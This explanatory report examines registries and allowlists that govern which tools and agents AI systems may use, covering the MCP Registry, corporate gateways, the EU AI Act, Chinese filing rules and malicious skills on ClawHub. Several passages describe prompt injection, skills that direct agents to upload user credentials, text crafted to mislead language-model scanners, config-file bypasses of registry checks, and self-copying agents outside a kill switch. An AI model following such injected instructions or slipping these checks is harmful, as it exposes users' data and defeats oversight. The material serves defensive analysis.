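# Governing centrally maintained registries that decide what AI systems may do

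## What a registry is and how it binds an AI system

A registry is a maintained list that people or programs consult before they act. Each entry names something (a file, a company, a software flaw, a tool), gives it a status and, in a well-kept registry, records the reason. The maintainer is the body that decides what goes on the list and what comes off. Banks, antivirus programs and government IT departments have used such lists for decades. Software companies now build them for AI systems too, mostly to control which outside services an AI system may use.

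A language model on its own only produces text. As *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes, the model suggests a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. An agent is an AI system that carries out such steps itself by calling tools, such as browsers, databases or payment services. A common standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Tool providers run "MCP servers", and an AI application retrieves a list of tools from each server and then calls them by name. According to the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. An agent can therefore reach a great many tools, and somebody has to decide which ones it may use.

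### Allowlists, blocklists and risk registries

A system with an allowlist permits only the things listed, while one with a blocklist permits everything else. The US standards institute, NIST, defines an allowlist as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision", and its definition of a blocklist replaces "allowed" with "blocked". The phrase "per policy decision" means that somebody chose each element, and they may have chosen badly.

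A risk registry, by contrast, records risks, often with a score, and leaves its users to decide what to do about them. The nearest official term is *Risk Register*, which NIST describes as a repository of information about risks over time.

Much of the experience with running such lists comes from three older kinds. One is the collection of malware signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files. Each antivirus company keeps its own collection, and its program typically blocks or quarantines any file that matches.

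Sanctions lists name people, companies and groups that others may not deal with. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the U.S. Treasury, keeps the main American one, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. If a party really is the one listed, its assets are frozen and Americans generally may not do business with it.

Vulnerability databases list flaws in software. The international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each known flaw a number. Authorised organisations, many of them software makers, issue the entries. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and product data to the entries. SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* reports that thousands of entries have gone without these additions. If a system's software matches an entry, the owner can see that the system has a known flaw, but the match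 does not trigger any action by itself.

### Laws, private settings and trained rules

A general law describes a class of acts or persons, and someone must then judge whether a given case falls under it. A registry names the cases in advance. The two often work together, as they do in sanctions law. According to OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, a page of answers for banks, a payment counts as blocked property if a blocked person owns half or more of a company with an interest in it, even if the company itself is not on any list. A program that only compares names will miss such a company. However, OFAC would not pursue a bank that merely passes the payment along if the bank has no direct relationship with the company and no reason to know who owns it.

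A company's private settings apply only to its own systems, and its administrators can change them without asking anyone outside the company. These settings can also override a registry. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, a company can set its own "managed allowlist" of MCP servers alongside a registry. According to VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, since version 1.145 a server that matches the allowlist may run even if it isn't in the registry, unless another rule prohibits it, and the editor blocks a server that appears only in the registry.

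Rules trained into a model are harder to inspect than either. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, but outsiders have no entry to look up, and changing the rule means changing the model. Under the tool specification of the Model Context Protocol, the model chooses a tool based on its reading of the situation, and training shapes that choice. A registry check happens after the choice and outside the model, so it gives the same answer however the model arrived at its request. But the check covers only what an entry can name, so an approved email tool stays approved even when the agent uses it to send the wrong file.

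### Five jobs, often in different hands

Running a registry involves five jobs: proposing an entry, deciding on it, distributing the list, enforcing it and hearing appeals. One body may do several of them. OFAC decides who goes on the SDN list, publishes it and considers requests to come off it, while banks do most of the day-to-day enforcement.

With AI tools, the jobs are divided among more parties. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, describe the example of the MCP Registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers. Publishers propose entries, and the registry accepts them on proof of identity and, for names based on a web domain, proof of control over that domain. It does not host or scan the code. Applications then fetch the list, or a private mirror of it, and serve their users from a stored copy. A server can therefore have a valid entry without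 anyone at the registry having judged it safe, which leaves that judgement to downstream companies.

Appeals are the least settled of the five. In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) propose a registry for whole agents and have built a prototype, but they leave open who should have the authority to revoke an entry. The division of labour matters most when something goes wrong. If a company refuses a harmless tool, it can blame the list, and the maintainer can reply that it never told companies to refuse tools.

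### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company's agent handles complaints and wants to call a tool named "issue_refund" on a payment provider's MCP server. An enforcement point between the agent and the server permits or refuses the call based on a registry lookup. The enforcement point may be an operating system, a bank's payment system or, as here, a gateway through which all the agent's traffic passes. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes the sequence for one commercial product.

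The model starts a call by picking a tool and sending a request. The current version of MCP requires many of these requests to carry the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the rest of the message. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The model can choose the wrong tool at this stage because the server's author writes the description it reads, and because a stranger can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent opens, an attack known as prompt injection.

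Next, the gateway intercepts the request. Google's product checks whether an access policy lets this agent reach the destination, and then whether the destination is listed in the company's registry. Agents can bypass both checks if a network administrator leaves open a route around the gateway. If the registry's operator lets it go offline, even approved servers can be blocked. Under Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, the rules for a coding agent, a machine that cannot reach the registry blocks every MCP server it would start. Where applications use stored copies of the registry, whoever sets the refresh interval decides how out of date those copies can get.

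The next step is to check whether the thing requested is the thing listed. Names are weak evidence of this, because two MCP servers may each offer a tool called "search", and under the MCP specification even server names need not be unique. *MCP private registry enforcement*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, states that GitHub's check, still in preview, compares only names or identifiers and can be bypassed by editing a configuration file. An employee in a hurry could make that edit, and the operator of a lookalike server could get past the check by using a listed name. GitHub recommends a stricter method instead.

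Whether the gateway allows a call depends on policy as well as the registry. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* explains that Google's access policies can contain both allow and deny rules, and that a deny rule overrides an allow rule. If no rule applies, the gateway blocks the call. A call to a destination missing from the registry can still go through if a policy explicitly includes the destination's address. If these checks pass, the gateway may also inspect the content for leaked data before forwarding the call.

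Administrators are the most likely source of error here. They may write a rule too broadly, or leave the gateway in its trial mode, which records violations but does not block them. They may also rely too much on a tool's labels. Google lets a rule depend on whether a tool is labeled "read-only", but MCP requires applications to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An administrator who permits every tool with that label is trusting whoever wrote it to be honest.

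The last step is logging. The MCP specification recommends that applications record tool use for audit, and Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* advises customers to report which calls "would have been blocked" before they switch enforcement on. If the operator logs only "refused", without the entry and the version of the list that led to the refusal, the payment provider has nothing specific to contest.

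### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when a registry lists something harmless as harmful, or a system wrongly matches something harmless to an entry. A false negative occurs when the registry omits something harmful, or the system fails to match it. For example, a bank that screens payments against the SDN list produces a false positive if its software stops a customer who merely shares a name with a listed person. It produces a false negative if a listed person gets a payment through under an unusual spelling.

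An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how false negatives and false positives relate. Say the bank screens 100,000 payments, ten of which involve listed persons, and the software flags 500, including nine of the ten. It has produced one false negative and 491 false positives. The software caught 90% of the real targets, but about 98% of its alerts were wrong. The bank needs both figures to judge its system correctly.

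For this reason OFAC wants a person to review an alert before a bank refuses a transaction. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* tells banks to research a hit first and, unless the match is exact or they have other evidence, to talk to OFAC before blocking anything. No person reviews an agent's tool call in this way unless the company adds that step.

### How a list comes to bind

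A list binds only when law, contract or a technical default gives it force, and the same list may bind different users in different ways. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which contains CVE entries for flaws that attackers have used. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix flaws by set deadlines. The urgency of a fix depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain. ExecutiveGov reports that the directive replaces two earlier ones, and the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timeline.

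A KEV entry can trigger a legal deadline for an agency. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the deadlines as 3 to 60 days. The directive applies to a contractor only if its contract requires compliance. CISA strongly encourages everyone else to follow it.

The law may make a list binding without requiring anyone to check it. OFAC states that no rule requires banks to use screening software. The law forbids dealing with a listed party, and banks automate their checks because checking millions of payments by hand is impractical.

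A technical default binds because software applies the list unless someone changes the setting. In the AgentHub prototype, search respects an entry's status by default, so a user who never changes the settings will not see a revoked agent presented as a healthy one. Setting the default gives a vendor considerable power. When VS Code changed its order of precedence in version 1.145, for example, a different list became decisive for companies that used both a registry and a managed allowlist. A default is formally the weakest of the three bonds, since someone with the right access can undo it, but it probably governs more decisions than the other two because most people leave settings alone.

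Defaults and policies can also make an informational list binding. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) describes a registry that helps employees find and install approved servers. Once an administrator selects the policy "Registry only", employees can use only the servers on that list.

The change can also happen without the maintainer doing anything. World-Check, a commercial database then owned by Thomson Reuters, was marketed as a service for clients to screen their own customers. It had no power to close accounts, but banks that relied on it did. The media-law blog Inforrm (2016) reported that it covered about 2.7 million people and organisations and listed some 93,000 of them as linked to terrorism. One of those was Finsbury Park Mosque in London, which had been run lawfully since 2005 and whose bank closed its account. Inforrm (2017) reports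 that World-Check's owner admitted in court that the "Terrorism" category was wrong, apologised and agreed to pay damages.

Staff at the bank may at least have read the mosque's profile, but with software flaws the step from information to verdict is often automatic. NIST's severity scores rate how serious a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security rules that shops accept when they take payment cards. Under those rules, an external scan passes only if it finds no flaw scored 4.0 or higher. Qualys' *PCI Pass/Fail Criteria* explains how one scanning company converts NIST's score into a pass or a fail. If an analyst raises a score from 3.9 to 4.0, every shop with that flaw on an outward-facing machine goes from passing to failing.

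## AI registries and legal lists now in use

AI registries range from catalogues that help people find tools to legal lists that can expose a company to heavy fines. A good test of how much a registry decides is what happens to a tool or AI system that is missing from it or that the maintainer removes.

### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry holds only names, descriptions and pointers to the code, so a server that is missing from it still works for anyone who knows where to find it. Absence is not in itself a bad sign because, according to Model Context Protocol, the registry does not accept private servers, such as those on a company's internal network.

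The maintainers keep their rules for removal short. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove four kinds of server:

- those with unlawful material, a group in which the policy counts hacking tools, obscenity and breaches of copyright
- malware, whatever its author meant to do with it
- spam, such as one server submitted many times under different names
- servers that do not function.

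They do not remove servers that are low-quality or buggy, have security vulnerabilities, duplicate other servers, or contain adult content. The policy gives no test for telling adult content from obscene content, or a criminal's hacking tool from a security tester's.

The maintainers deliberately keep servers with known security flaws in the registry because they want it to be open, and they rely on others for stricter moderation. These include the package registries that host the actual code, such as npm and PyPI, and "subregistries", which other companies build by copying the official list and adding their own ratings or security scans. GitHub runs a subregistry. The policy advises anyone who uses the official data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

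The maintainers of the MCP Registry could do little more with their present numbers. The charter that Model Context Protocol adopted for the group in April 2026 lists four members and one half-hour meeting a week. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. At that rate the registry grows by about 1,365 servers between meetings, so if the group spent the whole half hour on new servers, it would have about 1.3 seconds for each.

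Two measurements from August 2026 give an idea of the risk this openness brings. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran a pattern-matching scanner over the source code of 14,353 listed servers and found at least one apparent high-severity weakness in 11.14% of them. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real. After correcting for the error rate of each type of finding, Kraishan estimated that roughly 7.6% of the servers, or about 1,100, had such a weakness. Nobody has shown that attackers can exploit all of these suspicious code patterns. But the most common one, a server that accepts connections from the network without a login, is the sort of flaw that the policy leaves in place.

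The maintainers do undertake to remove broken servers. Afsar took a random sample of 400 from 7,258 active entries for servers that users install from npm and run on their own machines, and tried once to start each one. Of these, 150 (37.5%) failed to start, and another 53 needed credentials that Afsar did not supply. At a 37.5% failure rate, about 2,700 of the 7,258 servers would fail to start (2,400 to 3,100, allowing for sampling error). Some would probably start on a second attempt, but even if half did, more than 1,300 entries would still qualify for removal.

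When the maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted", but anyone can still read its metadata through the registry's programming interface. This is milder than the policy Model Context Protocol (2025) announced at the registry's launch, which let maintainers "retroactively remove" bad entries from public access. They now erase or overwrite metadata only in extreme cases, such as when the metadata itself is unlawful. The record stays readable because subregistries work from their own copies and use the "deleted" status to identify entries they should drop.

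A marketplace that takes its listings from the MCP Registry decides for itself whether to remove servers the registry has marked as deleted. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* recommends that downstream lists keep each server's status up to date and adds that they "may prefer to remove" deleted ones. A deleted server also keeps running on any machine where it is already installed, since the registry never held the code.

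A publisher who thinks the maintainers removed a server by mistake can appeal by opening a GitHub issue that names the server and explains why it does not meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and does not name anyone to hear the appeal. Publishers also cannot take down their own entries, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This informal procedure seems tolerable while removal does publishers so little harm, but it would seem much less adequate if large companies began to treat "deleted" as a final judgment on a server and blocked it everywhere.

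Companies that build on the registry depend on a system its maintainers describe as unfinished. The registry started as a preview, with no guarantee that its data would be kept, and the April charter set no target date for a stable version of its interface.

### Anthropic's directory

A company that runs its own directory can be much more selective. Anthropic keeps directories of MCP servers, plugins and skills (packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability) for users of its Claude models. To be listed, developers must give Anthropic a test account with sample data and at least three working examples. They must also verify that they own or control the web addresses their software connects to, with an exception for plugins. ClawHub, an open marketplace for skills, works more like the MCP Registry.

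Anthropic's directory terms do not oblige it to list any software, and they allow it to remove software "at any time for any reason" without liability to the developer. The reasons mentioned include user complaints, security concerns and changes to Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic may test the software but does not have to monitor it, and the developer must indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from it. The terms contain no appeal procedure.

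The MCP Registry publishes grounds for removal, but its maintainers seldom have time to apply them. Anthropic does more checking but makes fewer commitments. Its discretion is mostly an advantage for users, because the company can remove a suspicious tool without first proving that it broke a rule, but it is a serious business risk for a developer whose customers come through the directory. A developer who loses a listing loses visibility and perhaps trust, but not all access to Claude users, who can also connect a server by entering its address. The terms do not cover what happens to users who connected the tool before its removal.

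### Cloudflare's format for lists of agents

The MCP Registry and Anthropic's directories list tools that an agent might use. Website operators, by contrast, want to know which agents are visiting their sites. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, proposes a registry format for this purpose in *Beyond IP lists* (2025).

Cloudflare's proposal builds on digital signatures. An agent's operator signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. The website must first find that public key, which is easy for a famous search engine but hard for many little-known agents. A registry in Cloudflare's format is a plain text file of web addresses where operators publish their keys. Each operator can add a "card" with its name, a contact, the purpose of its visits and its expected request rate. Anyone can write and host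 such a file, and a website can load several at once.

Each website decides how to treat unlisted agents. By default, as Cloudflare describes it, a website lets everyone in and limits requests or takes other action only against operators who cause trouble. But a website could just as easily load one list and turn away every agent not on it. A valid signature shows which key signed a request, not whether the agent will behave well, and Cloudflare calls keys a "pseudonymous form of identity".

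Anyone can publish a list, so being removed from one may have little effect. Removal would matter more if most websites relied on the same list. Cloudflare is well placed to supply that list because it already publishes a registry of the bots and agents it trusts.

### Gates inside companies

Inside a company, whether an AI agent can connect to a tool can depend on whether the tool is listed in a registry. Google's gateway, for example, normally blocks agents from reaching unlisted tools. Google Cloud also gives every agent its own cryptographic identity, so an administrator can approve a tool for one agent and refuse it to another.

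All such lists have the weakness that two approved tools can be dangerous together. A tool that reads customer records and one that sends email may each be harmless, but an agent that uses both can leak the records. To address this, Google now lets administrators write "semantic governance policies", which are rules in ordinary language against unsafe combinations of tools. These rules can cover cases that a list of names cannot, but they must be interpreted each time, so their results are probably harder to predict than those of a lookup.

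Microsoft's equivalent is Agent 365, which went on general sale in May 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by 17 November. Once a company connects an outside platform, such as Salesforce's or Amazon's, Agent 365 automatically copies that platform's agents into the registry, so an agent may be registered without an administrator having examined it.

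Virtualization Review's *AI agents taking over the world* (2026) describes how employees can request an agent and administrators can allow or block it. Microsoft is also giving agents from other companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, identities in its own access system, and expects to finish in December 2026. A company can then revoke an agent's access without revoking the access of the employee who uses it.

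Agents that run on an employee's own computer are harder to control, and Microsoft's blocklist for them is much blunter. *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains how the blocklist works in Intune, Microsoft's device management software. An administrator looks up the product code of an unwanted application and adds it to a list of restricted software. If Intune finds that application on a laptop, it marks the laptop as non-compliant. If the employer has set the matching access rule, the whole laptop then loses access to protected company resources, even if the agent is not running. To restore access, the employee has to uninstall the application and request a new check.

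Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops, 60 of which have a restricted application installed, and only five people have used it in the past month. The rule cuts off all 60 laptops. If the administrator listed the application by mistake, 60 people lose access to their work, including 55 who hadn't used the application that month.

The blocklist also has large gaps. In the current preview, administrators cannot select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs, which are the forms many coding agents take. An employee whose desktop version of an agent is blocked may be able to install the same agent from npm, which the blocklist does not cover. An agent that works inside several host applications may need several entries, because Intune identifies the host rather than the agent.

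Microsoft's newer control lets an administrator limit what an approved agent may do, without relying on bans. For example, an agent may be allowed to read and write in a project folder but never to open the folder that holds passwords. When the agent requests a protected space to work in, Windows checks the request against these limits and denies whatever exceeds them. This seems a better way to handle approved tools that do the wrong thing, though at first it covers only agents that support the feature and that Microsoft's security software can identify, starting with command-line tools from GitHub and OpenAI.

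### The lists in the EU's AI Act

A company can switch off its own gate but not a legal list. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out two lists of uses and creates a database of systems, and the three work quite differently.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a blocklist of practices. The 2024 text lists eight, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the entries describe conduct rather than products, a program can't look up whether a given system is banned, and a regulator or court has to decide. Changing the list takes new legislation.

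Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that are permitted but "high-risk", in eight areas that include employment, education, credit, policing and migration. A company that sells a system for sorting job applications, for example, must manage the system's risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply to systems whose uses are not listed, unless they fall under the separate rules for regulated products such as medical devices. A provider can also argue that a listed system is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, but systems that profile people do not qualify.

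Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, without a new law. The Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. Either Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto a change. This is faster than legislation, but adding a dangerous use outside the eight areas would still require a new law.

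The Act also provides for an EU database in which providers must register most high-risk systems before putting them on the market. The public can read all of it except a section for police, migration and border systems. Providers enter the details themselves, so registration does not amount to approval. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Under Article 26, a public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is unregistered. The Act does not require private companies to make this check.

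The timetable for the high-risk rules has been uncertain, unlike that for the Article 5 bans. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses in Annex III, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it by up to sixteen months. The analyst Anton Leicht takes the view that the Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against the leading developers (reported in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

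Binding legal lists appear to remain rare. A study of rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. A regulator with a list of banned uses can punish a harmful use, but usually has to wait until somebody attempts it.

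### Filing in China and registration in New York

China goes further than the EU in making entry on a list a condition of offering a service. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public. Providers must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The August 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require a security assessment for generative services of this kind.

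In practice, regulators in China examine a generative service before its public release. TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from a Chinese standards committee, indicates the standard a service must meet. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. An application built on a model that someone else has already filed can go through a simpler local registration. The regulator publishes the list of filed services, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024.

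A provider that skips the process cannot lawfully offer such a service to the Chinese public, and regulators can order it to stop. They can also cancel an algorithm filing that a provider obtained with false documents. The generative AI measures do not cover companies that use a model only internally. The main objection is that regulators use the same filing to screen for dangerous output and political dissent, because the measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A refusal on either ground keeps the service off the market.

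New York's approach is far lighter. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers, meaning those that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to register with the state. An entry names a company and does not certify any of its models. Its use is mainly administrative, in that the state knows whom to hold to the Act's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. Staying off the register would not free a developer from those duties. (Governments can also bar a single AI supplier by name, through procurement or security powers that do not depend on any such register.)

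### Proposed registries of models and agents

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving governments more control by having each country keep a register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to enter a model before releasing it to the public and give details such as its size, the computing power and data used in training, safety test results and the security around it. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The paper compares this to the registers governments already keep for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material.

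The proposed registry would not license models or set safety standards for them. It would be enforced mainly through customers, because other companies would be allowed to use only registered models. A developer that failed to register would lose its market and could also be fined a percentage of its annual turnover. This design could suit the countries that Schwab and colleagues studied, which must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies [they] cannot license or tax". Such a country may have little power over a foreign developer, but it can regulate the businesses within its borders that use the model.

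The same feature is the proposal's main weakness. If businesses may use only registered models, an official can keep a model off the market by delaying or cancelling its entry, without showing that it is dangerous. The official would have most of the power of a licensing authority, but developers would have no published standards to cite when contesting a refusal. The proposal would need firm limits on the grounds for rejecting an entry, such as allowing rejection only when the information is incomplete or false. With such limits, the registry would give the government good information about the industry, but the government would need other laws to stop a dangerous model that was properly registered.

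*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme that would register individual agents. It addresses a gap in existing protocols, which can establish that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to grant the permission. Each agent would enter an independent registry as a "legal object" tied to at least one identified person or company. It would also have machine-readable legal terms, which software would evaluate each time the agent acts.

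An authority could then trace a harmful act to somebody it can sue or fine. The scheme also includes a "legal kill switch", which revokes an agent's authority to act. The paper argues that organisations should admit only registered agents, and it treats registration as a condition of taking part in the economy. An agent that was struck off would lose its counterparties, much as a person on a sanctions list loses access to banks.

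The agents most in need of a kill switch are the least likely to be in the registry. Blycha and colleagues warn of unregistered agents that can copy themselves, and they list participants outside the framework among the limits of their design. Revoking an agent's entry signals that others should refuse to deal with it but does not stop it from running, so revocation works only to the extent that banks, websites and companies check the registry. Blycha and colleagues also leave open who should govern the registry, and they have not yet tested the scheme empirically.

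## What an entry names and how a system is matched against it

A registry can only cover what its entries can identify. If a maintainer learns that a skill steals passwords and wants to keep agents from installing it, the entry could name the exact file, the skill or its publisher, a pattern in the code, or a kind of behaviour. A broader entry catches more variants of the skill but also more harmless skills.

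### Exact files

The narrowest entry is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing one byte produces a completely different hash. Two different files practically never share one, so a false positive almost always means the maintainer listed the wrong file.

An attacker can escape such an entry by adding a space to the file. A skill can also turn harmful while its hash stays the same. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found examples on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Some skills there send the agent to an outside web page for instructions, and whoever controls the page can change the instructions without changing the skill file.

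A hash also gives no protection unless someone checks the download against it. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, records that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing the integrity data that came with them. A tampered download could therefore be installed even if the registry held the right hash.

### Names and publishers

An entry that names a skill or its publisher still matches after the skill's file changes. This suits allowlists, because a company usually wants an approved tool to stay approved when its maker fixes a bug, but it also means the tool stays approved when its maker adds something harmful. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of malicious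 skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

Names work poorly on blocklists because attackers can easily change them. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills in a scan of ClawHub, notes that bad actors republish the same skill under new names or new accounts. The Hacker News reports that the security company Bitdefender saw attackers clone skills at scale and vary the names slightly.

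False positives include namesakes, a familiar problem with sanctions lists, and harmless products that share a publisher with a listed one. An unofficial copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* describes a rule that produces the second kind. If the registry's rule-based scanner marks one skill as malicious, even wrongly, all of the publisher's skills disappear from public view until an administrator lifts the hold.

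### Patterns in code

Antivirus companies ran into the limits of exact matching decades ago. When a company receives a suspicious file, an analyst or an automated system confirms that it is harmful before the company writes a signature for it. The signature can be a hash, which is enough to catch that one file. But attackers learned to generate new variants faster than anyone could list them, so the companies began to look for stretches of code that a whole family of malware shares. When attackers scrambled that code, the companies added rules about behaviour, such as stopping any program that suddenly starts to encrypt a user's documents.

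A pattern can catch variants that nobody has seen before. It misses variants whose authors have rewritten the relevant code, and it flags harmless software that happens to match. Companies therefore test new signatures against collections of harmless files before release, but these tests can miss a bad signature.

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released signature update 5958, which misidentified the Windows file svchost.exe as the virus W32/Wecorl.a. Many legitimate programs depend on this file. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. It also noted that malware often injects itself into the svchost.exe process. This may help explain why the signature matched the healthy file, though McAfee's first statement gave no cause.

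Many companies used a central McAfee tool to distribute updates. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, this tool appears to have spread the bad update faster. Repairs were slow because the affected machines were no longer on the network, so the tool could not undo the damage. McAfee withdrew the update and issued a small extra file that suppressed the false detection. Users could then restore the Windows file from quarantine, according to a notice on Microsoft's website, *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*.

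This false positive was more disruptive than one on a rare program would have been, because it hit a file that Windows cannot run without and the software acted on the match without asking anyone. (A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had a similar effect on a larger scale in 2024.) In a sympathetic comment under the Krebs on Security article, Al Huger, writing as an antivirus vendor, said that everyone wants more aggressive detection to keep up with fast-spreading malware, and that errors like this are the downside.

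### Kinds of behaviour

Skills are harder to match than ordinary programs because part of a skill is text that the agent reads and follows. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that claims to help with troubleshooting. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, its settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the report, and its script uploads the result. Each file looks fairly ordinary on its own.

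A scanner can look for such behaviour with fixed rules, which are fast and easy to audit but miss instructions in unfamiliar wording. It can instead run the skill in a sealed test environment, but some malware does nothing harmful when it detects one, and a test shows only what the skill does during that run. It can also use a language model to read the whole package and interpret its meaning, but the text may contain instructions designed to mislead the model.

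*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner flagged none of the harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. A scanner with much broader rules caught 85% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged half of the harmless ones. Scanners that used a language model generally did better, and the best overall caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

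Access to credentials or to data on the user's own machine was the most common cause of false alarms, at 36% of the findings examined. Many good skills need such access. For instance, a skill that makes phone calls for its user set off an alarm because it logs in by sending its access key to the service that issued the key.

In 64% to 90% of their misses, the scanners with a language model had detected the harmful part but rated it too low or dismissed it. One scanner often passed skills with malicious instructions because the package contained no program to carry them out, even though the instructions themselves were the attack.

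Tencent's scanner also changed its verdict on 64% of a set of skills from public registries when Yang and colleagues ran it three times. A publisher who fails this looser kind of check might therefore pass it later without having changed anything. A hash lookup gives the same answer every time, and a publisher can verify that answer.

### ClawHub and VirusTotal

In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious and that 335 seemed to come from a single campaign (Koi, 2026). The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and told the user to first install another program, which was malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% relied on such a fake prerequisite. Because the attackers kept the malware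 outside the package, a scanner that looked only for known malicious code in the package had little to match.

OpenClaw responded that month by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, check every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive, always with the same compression and timestamps, so that identical contents give an identical hash. It then looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal's AI has already analysed that archive, ClawHub gets the result immediately. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive, and a language model based on Google's Gemini reads it and summarises what the code does, rather than what the skill is described as doing.

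The archive also contains a small file with the publisher's details and version history, which makes the hash even narrower than it needs to be. If an attacker republishes the same skill from a new account, the publisher details change, so the hash should change too. The lookup would then fail, and the model would have to read the package afresh.

The model gives each skill one of three verdicts. ClawHub automatically approves a "benign" skill, puts a warning on a "suspicious" one but leaves it available, and immediately blocks downloads of a "malicious" one. It also rescans all active skills every day in case a clean one has turned bad.

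In its announcement, OpenClaw cautioned users that the scan was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result does not mean a skill is safe. Virus signatures will not match a skill that uses ordinary language to tell an agent to do something malicious, and a carefully written prompt injection will not appear in a threat database.

ClawHub has since revised the scheme. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Security Audits*, no longer lists VirusTotal as part of the audit. It lists scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent and ClawHub's own review system, which mainly checks whether a skill's requests and contents fit its stated purpose. According to the documentation, "powerful behavior is not automatically bad" if users would expect it, the publisher discloses it and it is proportionate to the task. This test can allow the phone-call skill's login, which a rule against sending credentials would forbid.

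One of ClawHub's current rules is much cruder. Tencent's scanner cannot inspect compiled Python code, so until Tencent fixes this, ClawHub rejects every skill that contains any. The rule probably excludes some harmless skills, but it prevents attackers from using compiled Python to hide malicious code from the scanner.

### What later audits found

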